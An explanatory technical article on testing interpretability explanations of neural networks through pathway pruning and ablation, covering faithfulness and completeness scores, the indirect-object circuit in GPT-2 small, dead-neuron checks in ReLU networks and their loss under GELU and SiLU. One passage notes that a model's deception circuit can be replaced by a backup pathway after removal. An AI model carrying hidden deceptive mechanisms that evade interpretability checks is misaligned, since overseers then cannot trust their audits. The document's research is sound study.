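# Pathway pruning and ablation as tests of faithfulness in densely activated transformers

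## What does it mean to test an explanation of a transformer by removing parts of it?

Pathway pruning and ablation are methods for testing explanations of neural networks. When a researcher has reason to think that a few parts of a network produce some behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, they can test this by switching off all the other parts and running the network again. If the output hardly changes, the explanation passes the test. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. Most work in this field now concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

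Later parts of a transformer take the outputs of earlier parts as input, so whoever removes a part has to choose a value to replace its output. How much passing the test can show depends on this choice and on how the parts of the transformer fit together.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit; the higher the logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. Between input and output the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as a running sum and called it the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds two terms to it:

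rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + attnᵢ + mlpᵢ

Layer i adds the outputs of its attention heads and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) to the residual stream. No component overwrites the stream, so a later layer can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits.

Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from every position up to that one and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from those positions and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently, so a layer with twelve heads adds twelve separate terms.

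The MLP works on one position at a time. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives its standard form:

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the stream at that position, and b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets. The matrix W₁ turns h into a longer vector, typically with four times as many entries, and each entry is a neuron. The activation function σ is applied to each entry separately, and the result is that neuron's activation. W₂ then combines the activations into the MLP's output. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which turns every negative number into exactly zero, so some neurons contribute nothing on a given input. GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions used in most current models, almost never give an exact zero.

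Removing one term from the sum also changes what every later component computes, because those components take their input from the stream. The formula for the stream omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component receives it. This rescaling also makes the effect of one term depend on the others.

### Circuits, masks and ablation

A graph can represent a transformer's computation. The nodes are attention heads, MLPs or single neurons, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output feeds into the second. A circuit is a part of this graph that, according to some explanation, carries out one task. A pathway is a set of neurons connecting input to output that a researcher keeps for one particular input while pruning the rest.

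A mask records what stays. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give every edge a value i, which is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The input to a node is then the sum, over all the edges that lead into it, of

i · z + (1 − i) · z′

where z is the output of the node at the other end of the edge and z′ is a replacement. With every i at 1 this is the ordinary model. With every i at 0, each node receives nothing but replacements. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 32,491 such edges even when the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, and a typical circuit keeps one or two per cent of them. The rest of the network runs on substitutes.

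Ablation replaces a component's output z with a baseline z′, which stands for the component's absence. The baseline may be zero, an average over many texts or the value from another text, among other choices. In the formula, z is the component's output in the masked run, not the ordinary one, so a component inside the circuit computes a new output when some of its inputs have been replaced.

### Indirect object identification

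The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with twelve layers of twelve heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Performance is measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

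Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but not which name. The 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

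That number covers only part of the model, because only attention heads were candidates for removal and the MLPs all stayed in place. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads do when the rest of the model is intact.

### The faithfulness score

Whether 87% is enough to call the explanation faithful depends partly on which of the word's two uses is meant, and confusing them causes problems. As a property, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the model performs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argued that faithfulness should come in degrees, since an explanation that simplifies a model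 will always be wrong somewhere. They also observed that the field had tests for faithfulness but no agreed formal definition. Many of the tests relied on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is not generally true, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result.

The faithfulness score is one of these tests. It estimates the property from how much behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it as

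(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average performance on the task, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the model with everything ablated has 1.0, and the circuit has 3.4. The score is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 0.8.

The score subtracts the fully ablated model's performance because that model may still perform above zero. Marks and colleagues replace activations with averages over the task's own data, so their empty circuit shows what the model achieves with information about the task but none about the particular sentence. The subtraction keeps that performance from counting toward the circuit's score. Without the subtraction, the score would be 3.4 / 4.0, or 0.85, and the 87% for IOI is a plain ratio of this kind. But the subtraction also makes the score depend heavily on the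 floor, which in turn depends on the baseline. If the fully ablated model had reached 3.0 instead of 1.0, the same circuit with the same output would score 0.4.

The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name, so a circuit that leaves them out can do better at the task than the full model. In the example above, a circuit with a logit difference of 4.6 would score 1.2, which is a worse match to the model than 1.0. Averaging can also hide mismatches, because a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and falls short on others can still average 1.0.

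Hanna and colleagues instead take the score's floor from a corrupted input. For IOI, they change the second "John" to a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Some researchers drop the floor and compare the full next-token probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

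A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to show why neither property implies the other. If the output needs both A and B, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary but neither is sufficient alone. When either A or B is enough to produce the output, each is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still works if one is ablated.

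Another of their examples shows how a component can look sufficient when it is not. In an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If a researcher pastes the neuron's usual activation into a run on random words, the model predicts "Prize" again. The neuron seems sufficient on its own, but the pasted activation already depends on the head's output. A masked run avoids this flaw because each kept component must recompute its activation from the inputs it receives, so the neuron would fail without the head.

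The either-or case causes more trouble for circuits. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, where either is enough for the right answer. An explanation that names only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score and misses half of the computation. To catch this, researchers measure circuit completeness: how fully the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is ablated. (The completeness axiom, a rule about how attribution scores must add up, is a separate matter.) Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same fraction as before, with the model minus the circuit in the place of the circuit:

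(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal value is now 0. If ablating the circuit in the earlier example leaves a logit difference of 1.6, the result is 0.2, so a fifth of the behaviour remains without the parts that supposedly produce it. In the model with two identical circuits, the result is 1, the worst possible value.

Wang and colleagues set a harder test, in which the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so they had to sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the circuit's performance and the model's. But a greedy search, which added heads to the subset one at a time to widen the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit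 was incomplete by this standard.

They also tried a simpler circuit, without the heads that work against the right name and without a set of backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit looks at least as good on faithfulness alone, but tests with random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

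Later work has mostly given up the subset test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) removes the whole circuit instead, arguing that too small a sample of subsets gives unreliable results. This takes far less computation, but it tests only one of the 67 million subsets, and that one may not reveal a gap. Comparison with chance is a useful addition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. This rules out the possibility that any set of edges of that size would have worked as well.

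### From a surviving output to a mechanism

Researchers use these tests to infer that if pruning preserves the output, the part they kept is how the model computes it. Safety researchers need this inference to hold because they hope to use circuits to oversee AI systems and, in particular, as Arora and colleagues write, to find reasoning steps that do not appear in a model's written output. If the inference fails, they may declare a model safe after studying the wrong mechanism. They may also announce that they have removed a circuit for deception when a backup pathway has taken its place, as in a case that Barez and colleagues describe.

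Hanna and colleagues reasonably argue that faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the model, because conclusions from a circuit that behaves differently could mislead. But passing a faithfulness test is weaker evidence than conclusions about the model require. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a circuit experiment supports a claim about what the chosen ablation did on the prompts the researchers tried. It does not yet single out one place in the model as the source of the behaviour.

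Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores shift a great deal with seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate. They concluded that the choice of ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform. In the IOI test, for example, the averages that replaced the other heads still carried the information that a name was due, so the 26 heads only had to supply which name it was. If researchers had used zeros instead of averages, the 26 heads would also have had to make up for the information the averages carried.

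Replacement also changes the conditions in which the kept parts work. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a circuit can score well because it suits the replacement values, and not because the intact model uses it. A low score can also mislead. Zeros may lie so far outside a component's normal range that the model breaks even when the ablated parts were unimportant, and the low score is then poor evidence against the circuit. ReLU networks seemed to avoid this problem, because many of their neurons already output zero on ordinary inputs.

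## How was pathway pruning meant to work in ReLU networks, and how did it fail there?

A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so it often outputs zero even without pruning. Researchers studying image classifiers took advantage of this by looking for a few neurons that were enough to produce a given prediction, setting all the others to zero, and treating the remaining neurons as the pathway the network had used.

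### Exact zeros

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, recommended ReLU partly because it sets many activations to exactly zero. In a network with random initial weights, about half of the hidden neurons output zero on a given input. Training can raise that share, and classifiers of handwritten digits stayed accurate until about 85% of their activations were zero. Glorot and colleagues described the computation as selecting a path through the network. The input determines which neurons are active, and as long as that set stays the same, the output is a linear function of the input. Small changes to the input mostly leave the set unchanged, but a large enough change switches some neurons on or off.

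In *Network Trimming* (2016), Hu, Peng and colleagues measured how often neurons output zero in VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier with sixteen layers. They used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The average share of zeros ranged from 31% in the second layer to 93% in the last convolutional layer. A neuron that outputs zero on nearly every image contributes little, so they deleted such neurons from two layers to make the network smaller, then retrained the rest. The retrained network was 2.6 times smaller and slightly more accurate, at 70.4% instead of 68.4%.

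An explanation of a single prediction has to come from the trained network as it stands, because retraining would change the network being explained. It also has to come from the neurons that were active on that one image, because a neuron that is off for one image may be essential for another. *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (Khakzar, 2023) reports that roughly 60% of all neurons in VGG networks are active on an average image.

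The zeros in ReLU networks also seemed to make zero the right baseline for ablation. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) interpreted a positive activation as the detection of some feature in the image, and a zero as the absence of that feature. On this view, a dead neuron, one with zero activation, contributes nothing to the response. They proved a lemma that a dead neuron's Shapley value, which averages its effect over all combinations of the other neurons in its layer, is zero. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the dead neuron's term in that sum is already zero, so replacing its activation with zero changes nothing, whichever other neurons in its layer are present.

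The lemma depends on zero being the right baseline. If a neuron usually outputs 2 but outputs 0 for one image, that 0 may be informative, and comparing it with the neuron's average activation would give the neuron some credit. The lemma also takes the activations in the neuron's layer as given, so it does not cover what happens to a dead neuron when pathway pruning prunes earlier layers.

### The pruning objective

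Let Φ(x) be the network's response to an input x, and let m be a mask with one entry per neuron and zero as the baseline. The pruning objective is then to

minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m)) subject to ‖m‖₀ ≤ κ

Here Φ(x; m) is the masked network's response, L measures how far that response is from the original, and ‖m‖₀ is the number of neurons kept, which may not exceed κ. Lowering κ as far as possible while preserving the original response gives the smallest pathway that preserves it. A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ possible masks, which is too many to try.

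In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, proposed a method that avoids this search. (They are not the team that studied IOI.) Their method, distillation guided routing, replaces the zeros and ones with adjustable gates. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. Each channel gets a gate λ that multiplies its output, and the method adjusts all the gates for a single image to

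minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; Λ)) + γ Σ|λ|, with every λ ≥ 0

where Λ stands for all the gates together. The loss L is now the cross-entropy between the full network's class probabilities and those of the gated network. The correct label plays no part, so the method can also explain a wrong prediction. The second term is a penalty on the sum of the gates, which pushes most of them to zero, and γ, set to 0.05, determines how strong it is. All gates start at 1 and change over 30 steps of gradient descent. They may rise above 1, up to a limit of 10, to make up for what later layers lose when other gates close. From the 30 steps, the method picks the gates with the lowest total loss among those that leave the most probable class unchanged. If there are none, it resets every gate to 1.

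The resulting pathways were small. On VGG-16, Wang and colleagues kept 13.5% of the channels on average. Two simpler methods, which removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations until the predicted class changed, kept about 89%. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues reported similar results for the classifiers AlexNet (22.4%) and ResNet-50 (12.0%). The gated VGG-16 was exactly as accurate as the full one because the method required the top class to stay the same. A less circular measure, how often the correct class was among the five most probable, fell only from 90.0% to 88.5%.

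Wang and colleagues also tested whether the channels were necessary. When they switched off only the 1% of each pathway's channels with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels, accuracy dropped by 33.8 percentage points. A classifier given only the gate values could often distinguish ordinary photographs from adversarial ones, which contain small changes designed to cause a mistake. By the standards of sufficiency and necessity, the method seemed to have found the parts of the network that mattered for each image.

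### Two pathways with the same output

A network of four neurons is enough to show what the pruning objective can miss. Let the input be x = 1, and let

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x)
c = ReLU(a)
d = ReLU(a − 2b)
y = c + d

In the full network, a, b and c are all 1. The input to d is 1 − 2 = −1, so d is dead, and the output y is 1. The route from input to output runs through a and c.

Keeping a and c and setting the others to zero gives 1, as it should. But keeping only a and d also gives 1. With b at zero, the input to d becomes 1 − 0 = 1, so d turns on and supplies the output that used to come from c.

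| Neurons kept | a | b | c | d | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a and c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a and d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pruning objective cannot separate the two pathways, since both have two neurons and match the response perfectly. Testing more inputs would not help, because the full network and both pathways output x for every positive x and 0 for every other x. But d is zero on every input in the full network, so it plays no part in that network's computation. A researcher cannot tell from outputs alone that the pathway of a and c is preferable, but can reject the pathway of a and d by recording which neurons are dead in the full network.

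A common shortcut for ranking neurons also misses this. Rerunning the network without each neuron is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect of removing a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Neuron b feeds only into d, which is off, so a slight change to b does nothing and its estimated effect is zero. But removing b raises the output from 1 to 2. Removing either c or d then brings it back to 1, so the two removals score the same on the objective.

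Guided routing can fail here even when all gates start at 1. At first neither b nor d affects the output, so only the penalty acts on their gates, lowering both at the same rate. Once b's gate is less than half of a's, the input to d becomes positive. d's gate is still about 0.5 at that point, so d begins to contribute to the output, and the optimisation can use it in place of c.

### The test on VGG-16

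Khakzar and colleagues set out to show that this can happen in a real network. They wrote a greedy pruning algorithm designed to find irrelevant pathways while still pursuing the pruning objective. It starts with all neurons and scores each one by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient. It then removes the lowest-scoring neurons, recomputes the scores for the smaller network, and repeats this until few enough neurons are left. Dead neurons score zero, so an ordinary greedy algorithm would remove them first, but this one keeps them and removes the lowest-scoring of the others. Each removal changes the inputs to later layers, so some of the dead neurons it kept turn on and become part of the pathway.

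Khakzar and colleagues ran this algorithm and guided routing on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons each time. About 69% of the neurons that the greedy algorithm kept had been dead in the original network, compared with about 8% for guided routing with all gates starting at 1. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways moved further from the originally active neurons. Pathways from the pruning methods also contained originally dead neurons when the researchers kept 20% or 1% of the network.

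About 40% of VGG's neurons are dead on an average image, so a random choice across the whole network would give a pathway that is about 40% dead. The greedy algorithm's 69% is well above that, although a pathway drawn mostly from the last convolutional layers, where Hu and colleagues found up to 93% zeros, could reach 69% by chance. Finding bad pathways with an algorithm designed to look for them shows only that they exist, not how often ordinary pruning selects one.

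Guided routing is better evidence on that point because it was a serious method that wasn't designed that way. Its 8% is far below chance, and a defender could fairly say that most of each pathway was sound. Khakzar and colleagues suggested that this is why Wang and colleagues had found meaningful pathways. But the method stayed close to the active neurons because of its starting point, since the same objective gave worse results when the gates started at random. With all gates at 1, the network begins in its ordinary state, with its dead neurons still dead. Random gates disturb every layer before the first step, so some dead neurons may already be on when the optimisation begins.

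On the conference poster for the same work, Khakzar and colleagues added that the pathways from different pruning methods did not overlap, and concluded that many pathways satisfy the objective. If so, finding one of these pathways gives little evidence about which neurons the network used.

### Images generated from pathways

Selecting neurons that were dead in the original run is a formal defect, but it doesn't show whether the selected neurons had anything to do with the picture. To test this, Khakzar and colleagues used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until it produces the strongest possible response. They restricted the network to one pathway at a time and compared the resulting images.

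One example was a photograph of figs. The full network produced an image with typical features of the class "fig". Restricting the network to the neurons that had been active on the photograph produced an image that resembled the photograph, so the list of active neurons alone held a good deal of information about the picture. When the pruning methods cut the pathways down to 2% of the neurons, the results looked something like noise, except with guided routing whose gates started at 1.

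For a photograph of a bird, visualisations showed that the top neuron selected by guided routing from gates of 1 in the last convolutional layer responded to feathers. The top neurons selected by the other pruning methods responded to features unrelated to the picture. These are a few examples judged by eye, so they would be weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the counts of dead neurons.

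Khakzar and colleagues proposed choosing neurons by their contribution to the response instead. One of their two methods uses the same score as the greedy algorithm, activation times gradient, but computes it only once, on the intact network, and keeps the highest-scoring neurons. The other uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. The pathways from both methods gave images of figs for the first photograph, and for the second their top neuron responded to the bird's eye. The pathways contain no dead neurons, but this is not independent evidence for the methods, since both scores are zero for any neuron whose activation is zero.

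### Activation patterns and local linearity

The record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input is called an activation pattern. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, used such patterns to work out how far an input can change before a ReLU network starts to behave differently. While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron, bounded by the surfaces on which some neuron's z is exactly zero. The distance from x to the surface belonging to one neuron is

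|z| / ‖∇ₓz‖

where ∇ₓz is the gradient of z with respect to the input. The smallest of these distances is the radius of the largest ball around x in which no neuron switches. In the four-neuron network at x = 1, every neuron has a distance of 1, and the pattern indeed holds until x falls to 0.

Khakzar and colleagues applied this result to pathways. For the proof, they froze each neuron outside the pathway at its original value on x, rather than setting it to zero as pruning does. This changes nothing at x, so every neuron in the pathway keeps the same z. If all of them are active, every z is positive, so the smallest distance is also positive and the frozen network is linear in some ball around x. Pathways chosen by contribution always meet this condition because they contain only active neurons, but pathways found by pruning may include inactive ones.

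The theorem's guarantee is limited. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, the full network is also linear around x unless some neuron's z is exactly zero, and the ball may be tiny in either case. Freezing also cannot test whether a pathway is good, because keeping every other neuron at its original value leaves the output on x unchanged whichever neurons the pathway contains.

The frozen network is used to trace a pathway back to the image. Frozen neurons pass on no gradient, so the network's gradient shows which pixels affect the response through the pathway. To check these pixel scores, Khakzar and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from a set of bird photographs, retrained a classifier on what was left and measured its accuracy. They did this for several amounts of deletion and took the area under the resulting curve, where a lower value means the deleted pixels mattered more.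 Pathways chosen with integrated gradients scored 0.099, compared with 0.242 for integrated gradients computed directly on the pixels. Grad-CAM, an established method, did about as well as the pathways, at 0.096. The neurons with the largest contributions therefore lead back to pixels that matter for the task, but this supports the pathways themselves only indirectly.

### Dead neurons as a check

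A researcher can also enforce the list of dead neurons during the search instead of checking it afterwards. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) did this for pixel-based explanations in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their method looks for a small part of an image that is enough for the network to predict a given class, and sets the other pixels to a neutral grey. Such a search can produce false evidence, because some scattered pixels may activate neurons that the whole image did not. They therefore allowed the reduced image to activate a neuron only if the original image did.

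They tried it on a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. The search produced an "explanation" for why VGG-16 should see a limousine in the picture, but could not do so once the rule was applied. Khakzar and colleagues later found the same kind of failure inside the network, and the same information prevented it.

A pathway that depends on dead neurons cannot be how the network produced its answer, but excluding those neurons does not rule out every bad pathway. Suppose that c and d in the small network are both ReLU(a − 0.5b), so that at x = 1 each outputs 0.5 and y is again 1. Keeping only a and d removes b, which raises d to 1 and leaves y at 1. No neuron in this pathway was dead, yet the pathway omits c, which supplied half of the original output, and doubles d's activation. The full rule of Wagner and colleagues also forbids any activation from exceeding its original value, so it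 would reject this pathway.

Pruning was therefore already a weak test in ReLU networks, which suited it best. Many neurons in these networks normally output zero, but a pruned pathway could still preserve the response by using neurons that had been off in the original network. Researchers could detect this by running the unpruned network once and recording which neurons output exactly zero. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for influential paths in networks with smooth activation functions, where no comparable record was available.

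## What is lost when no neuron is ever exactly off?

The check on dead neurons depends on exact zeros, which GELU and SiLU almost never output. A single run of a language model that uses these activation functions still shows how active each neuron was, but not which neurons were off.

### GELU, SiLU and gated layers

ReLU multiplies its input z by 1 if z is positive and by 0 if it is negative. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, made this choice gradual. They imagined multiplying z by either 1 or 0 at random, with 1 becoming more likely as z grows, and took the average result:

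GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most z. SiLU has the same form, with the logistic function in place of Φ:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU and GELU both multiply z by a factor strictly between 0 and 1, so the result is zero only when z is zero. As z decreases from zero, both functions fall to a negative minimum and then rise back towards zero without reaching it. SiLU's minimum is about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28, according to *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and GELU's is about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75.

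| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

GELU approaches zero much faster than SiLU as its input becomes more negative. A computer may even round GELU's output to exactly zero when the input is strongly negative, but whether it does depends on the precision of the number format.

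Many models also use a gated layer, which has a third matrix, W₃. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced the version called SwiGLU:

W₂ (SiLU(W₁h) ⊙ W₃h)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each neuron's activation is now the product of its gate value after SiLU and the matching entry of W₃h, which can be any number, positive or negative. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Prox* that SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated layer in current language models, and list Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

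A neuron can have a large activation even when its gate is nearly closed. Suppose a neuron has a gate input of −4, which gives a gate value of only −0.072. Multiplying this by a partner value of 20 gives an activation of −1.44. A second neuron with a gate input of 1 and a partner value of 1 has a much more open gate, but its activation is 0.73, about half the size of the first neuron's. With ReLU as the gate function, the first neuron's activation would be exactly zero, however large its partner value.

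### Dead neurons, linear regions and quiet neurons

Khakzar and colleagues checked whether pathways in VGG-16 contained dead neurons, meaning neurons whose activation is exactly zero for the given input. A SwiGLU model has no dead neurons, so every pathway passes this check. A researcher could count activations with magnitude below a chosen threshold as off, but whether a pathway passes would then depend on the threshold.

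The size of an activation also does not show how close the neuron is to turning on. As its input becomes more negative, SiLU falls to a minimum and then rises back toward zero, so an activation of −0.01 can come from an input of about −0.02 or about −6.5. A small increase in input would turn the neuron on in the first case but barely change its activation in the second, yet a threshold on activation size treats both cases the same.

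Smooth activation functions also remove the exactly linear regions, whose size Lee and colleagues measured by the distance to the nearest switching point. GELU and SiLU have no such point. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the second derivative of GELU, which measures how fast its slope changes, as φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the height of the normal curve at z. It is zero only at z = ±√2, so GELU has no straight stretch. A linear approximation can still be made around any input, but it becomes inexact as soon as the input moves.

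A neuron with an activation close to zero may still contribute to the layer's output. Unlike removing a dead neuron, setting an activation of −0.01 to zero changes that output by 0.01 times the neuron's outgoing weights. This is probably harmless for one neuron, but the changes could add up across the thousands of neurons in a layer.

### The four-neuron network with SiLU

The small network from the ReLU discussion shows all of this at once. Its connections stay the same, and SiLU replaces ReLU:

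a = SiLU(x)
b = SiLU(x)
c = SiLU(a)
d = SiLU(a − 2b)
y = c + d

At x = 1, the full network and some pruned versions give these values:

| Neurons kept | a | b | c | d | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.24 | 0.26 |
| a and c | 0.73 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| a and d | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| a, c and d | 0.73 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

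With ReLU, d was dead and the pathway of a and c reproduced the output exactly. With SiLU, d subtracts 0.24 from the output, so leaving it out nearly doubles the result. The pathway of a and d gives the same wrong answer, also off by 0.24. Keeping no neurons is hardly worse, with an error of 0.26. Only keeping all four neurons gives a smaller error.

The two pathways therefore still tie on the pruning objective, and a researcher can no longer break the tie by checking which neurons were off in the full run, because none were. The researcher could instead compare each kept neuron's activation with its original value. In the pathway of a and c, both neurons keep their original values, while in the pathway of a and d, d goes from −0.24 to 0.49. This comparison correctly favours a and c, but that pathway still gives almost twice the right output. In a deep network, nearly every removal also shifts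 all the later neurons a little, so the researcher has to decide how much change is too much.

The example also shows the loss of linearity. Doubling x from 1 to 2 doubles the ReLU network's output but raises the SiLU network's output nearly fivefold, from 0.26 to 1.25. At x = −1, where every ReLU neuron outputs zero, all four SiLU neurons are active and y is about 0.04.

Smoothness helps in one respect. In the ReLU network, the gradient didn't show that b mattered. With SiLU, multiplying activation by gradient gives an estimate of −0.24 for b's effect on the output. The actual effect is −0.73, so the estimate has the right sign but only a third of the size.

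### Many small contributions

Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. Suppose that ten of them each add 1 to the logit difference on some prompt, and that each of the other 14,326 changes it by 0.002. Anyone ranking neurons by the size of their effect would keep the ten, which add 10 in total, and drop the rest.

The sum of the remaining contributions depends on their signs. If they all have the same sign, they total about 29, nearly three times as much as the ten large contributions. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and a typical total is 0.002 × √14,326, or about 0.24. If 70% of them have the same sign, the total is about 11.5, still more than that of the ten large ones. The size of individual activations is therefore not enough to determine whether the small ones matter together.

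An experiment by Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, suggests that they sometimes do. The researchers trained gated language models that used ReLU for positive gate inputs and chose randomly between SiLU and ReLU for negative ones. After training, they ran the models with ReLU throughout, so the only change was that the remaining negative gate values, none below −0.28, became zero.

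This raised the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, from 2.145 to 2.507 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 1.999 to 2.889 in a model with 3 billion. In the larger model, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell by more than half.

Some of those small gates may have had large partners, so the damage may not have come only from small products. The damage does show that zero was a poor substitute for values close to zero. When the researchers used ReLU for the last 5% of training, the losses were 2.148 and 2.002, almost as low as with the random mixture. These models could work without the small negative gates, but only after their weights had adapted.

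### Critical sparsity

Dense activations are still very unevenly distributed. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) examined several layers of LLaMA-2 and found that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU were negative, which leaves most of the gates near zero. It takes an experiment to determine whether a model can do without these near-zero values.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) tested this on the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Its top-p rule ranks the entries of a vector by absolute value, keeps the fewest top entries that make up at least a share p of the total, and sets the others to zero. For example, the absolute values of the vector (5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2) add up to 10, so with p = 0.9 the rule keeps the first three entries and zeroes the rest, a sparsity of 50%.

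Szatkowski and colleagues tried a range of values for p, using the same value in every layer, and measured accuracy on nine benchmarks without retraining the models. They defined critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The figures below are averages over the benchmarks. "Products" are the neurons' full activations (gate times partner), and "gates" are the gate values alone.

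| Model | Critical sparsity of products | Critical sparsity of gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66% | 40% |

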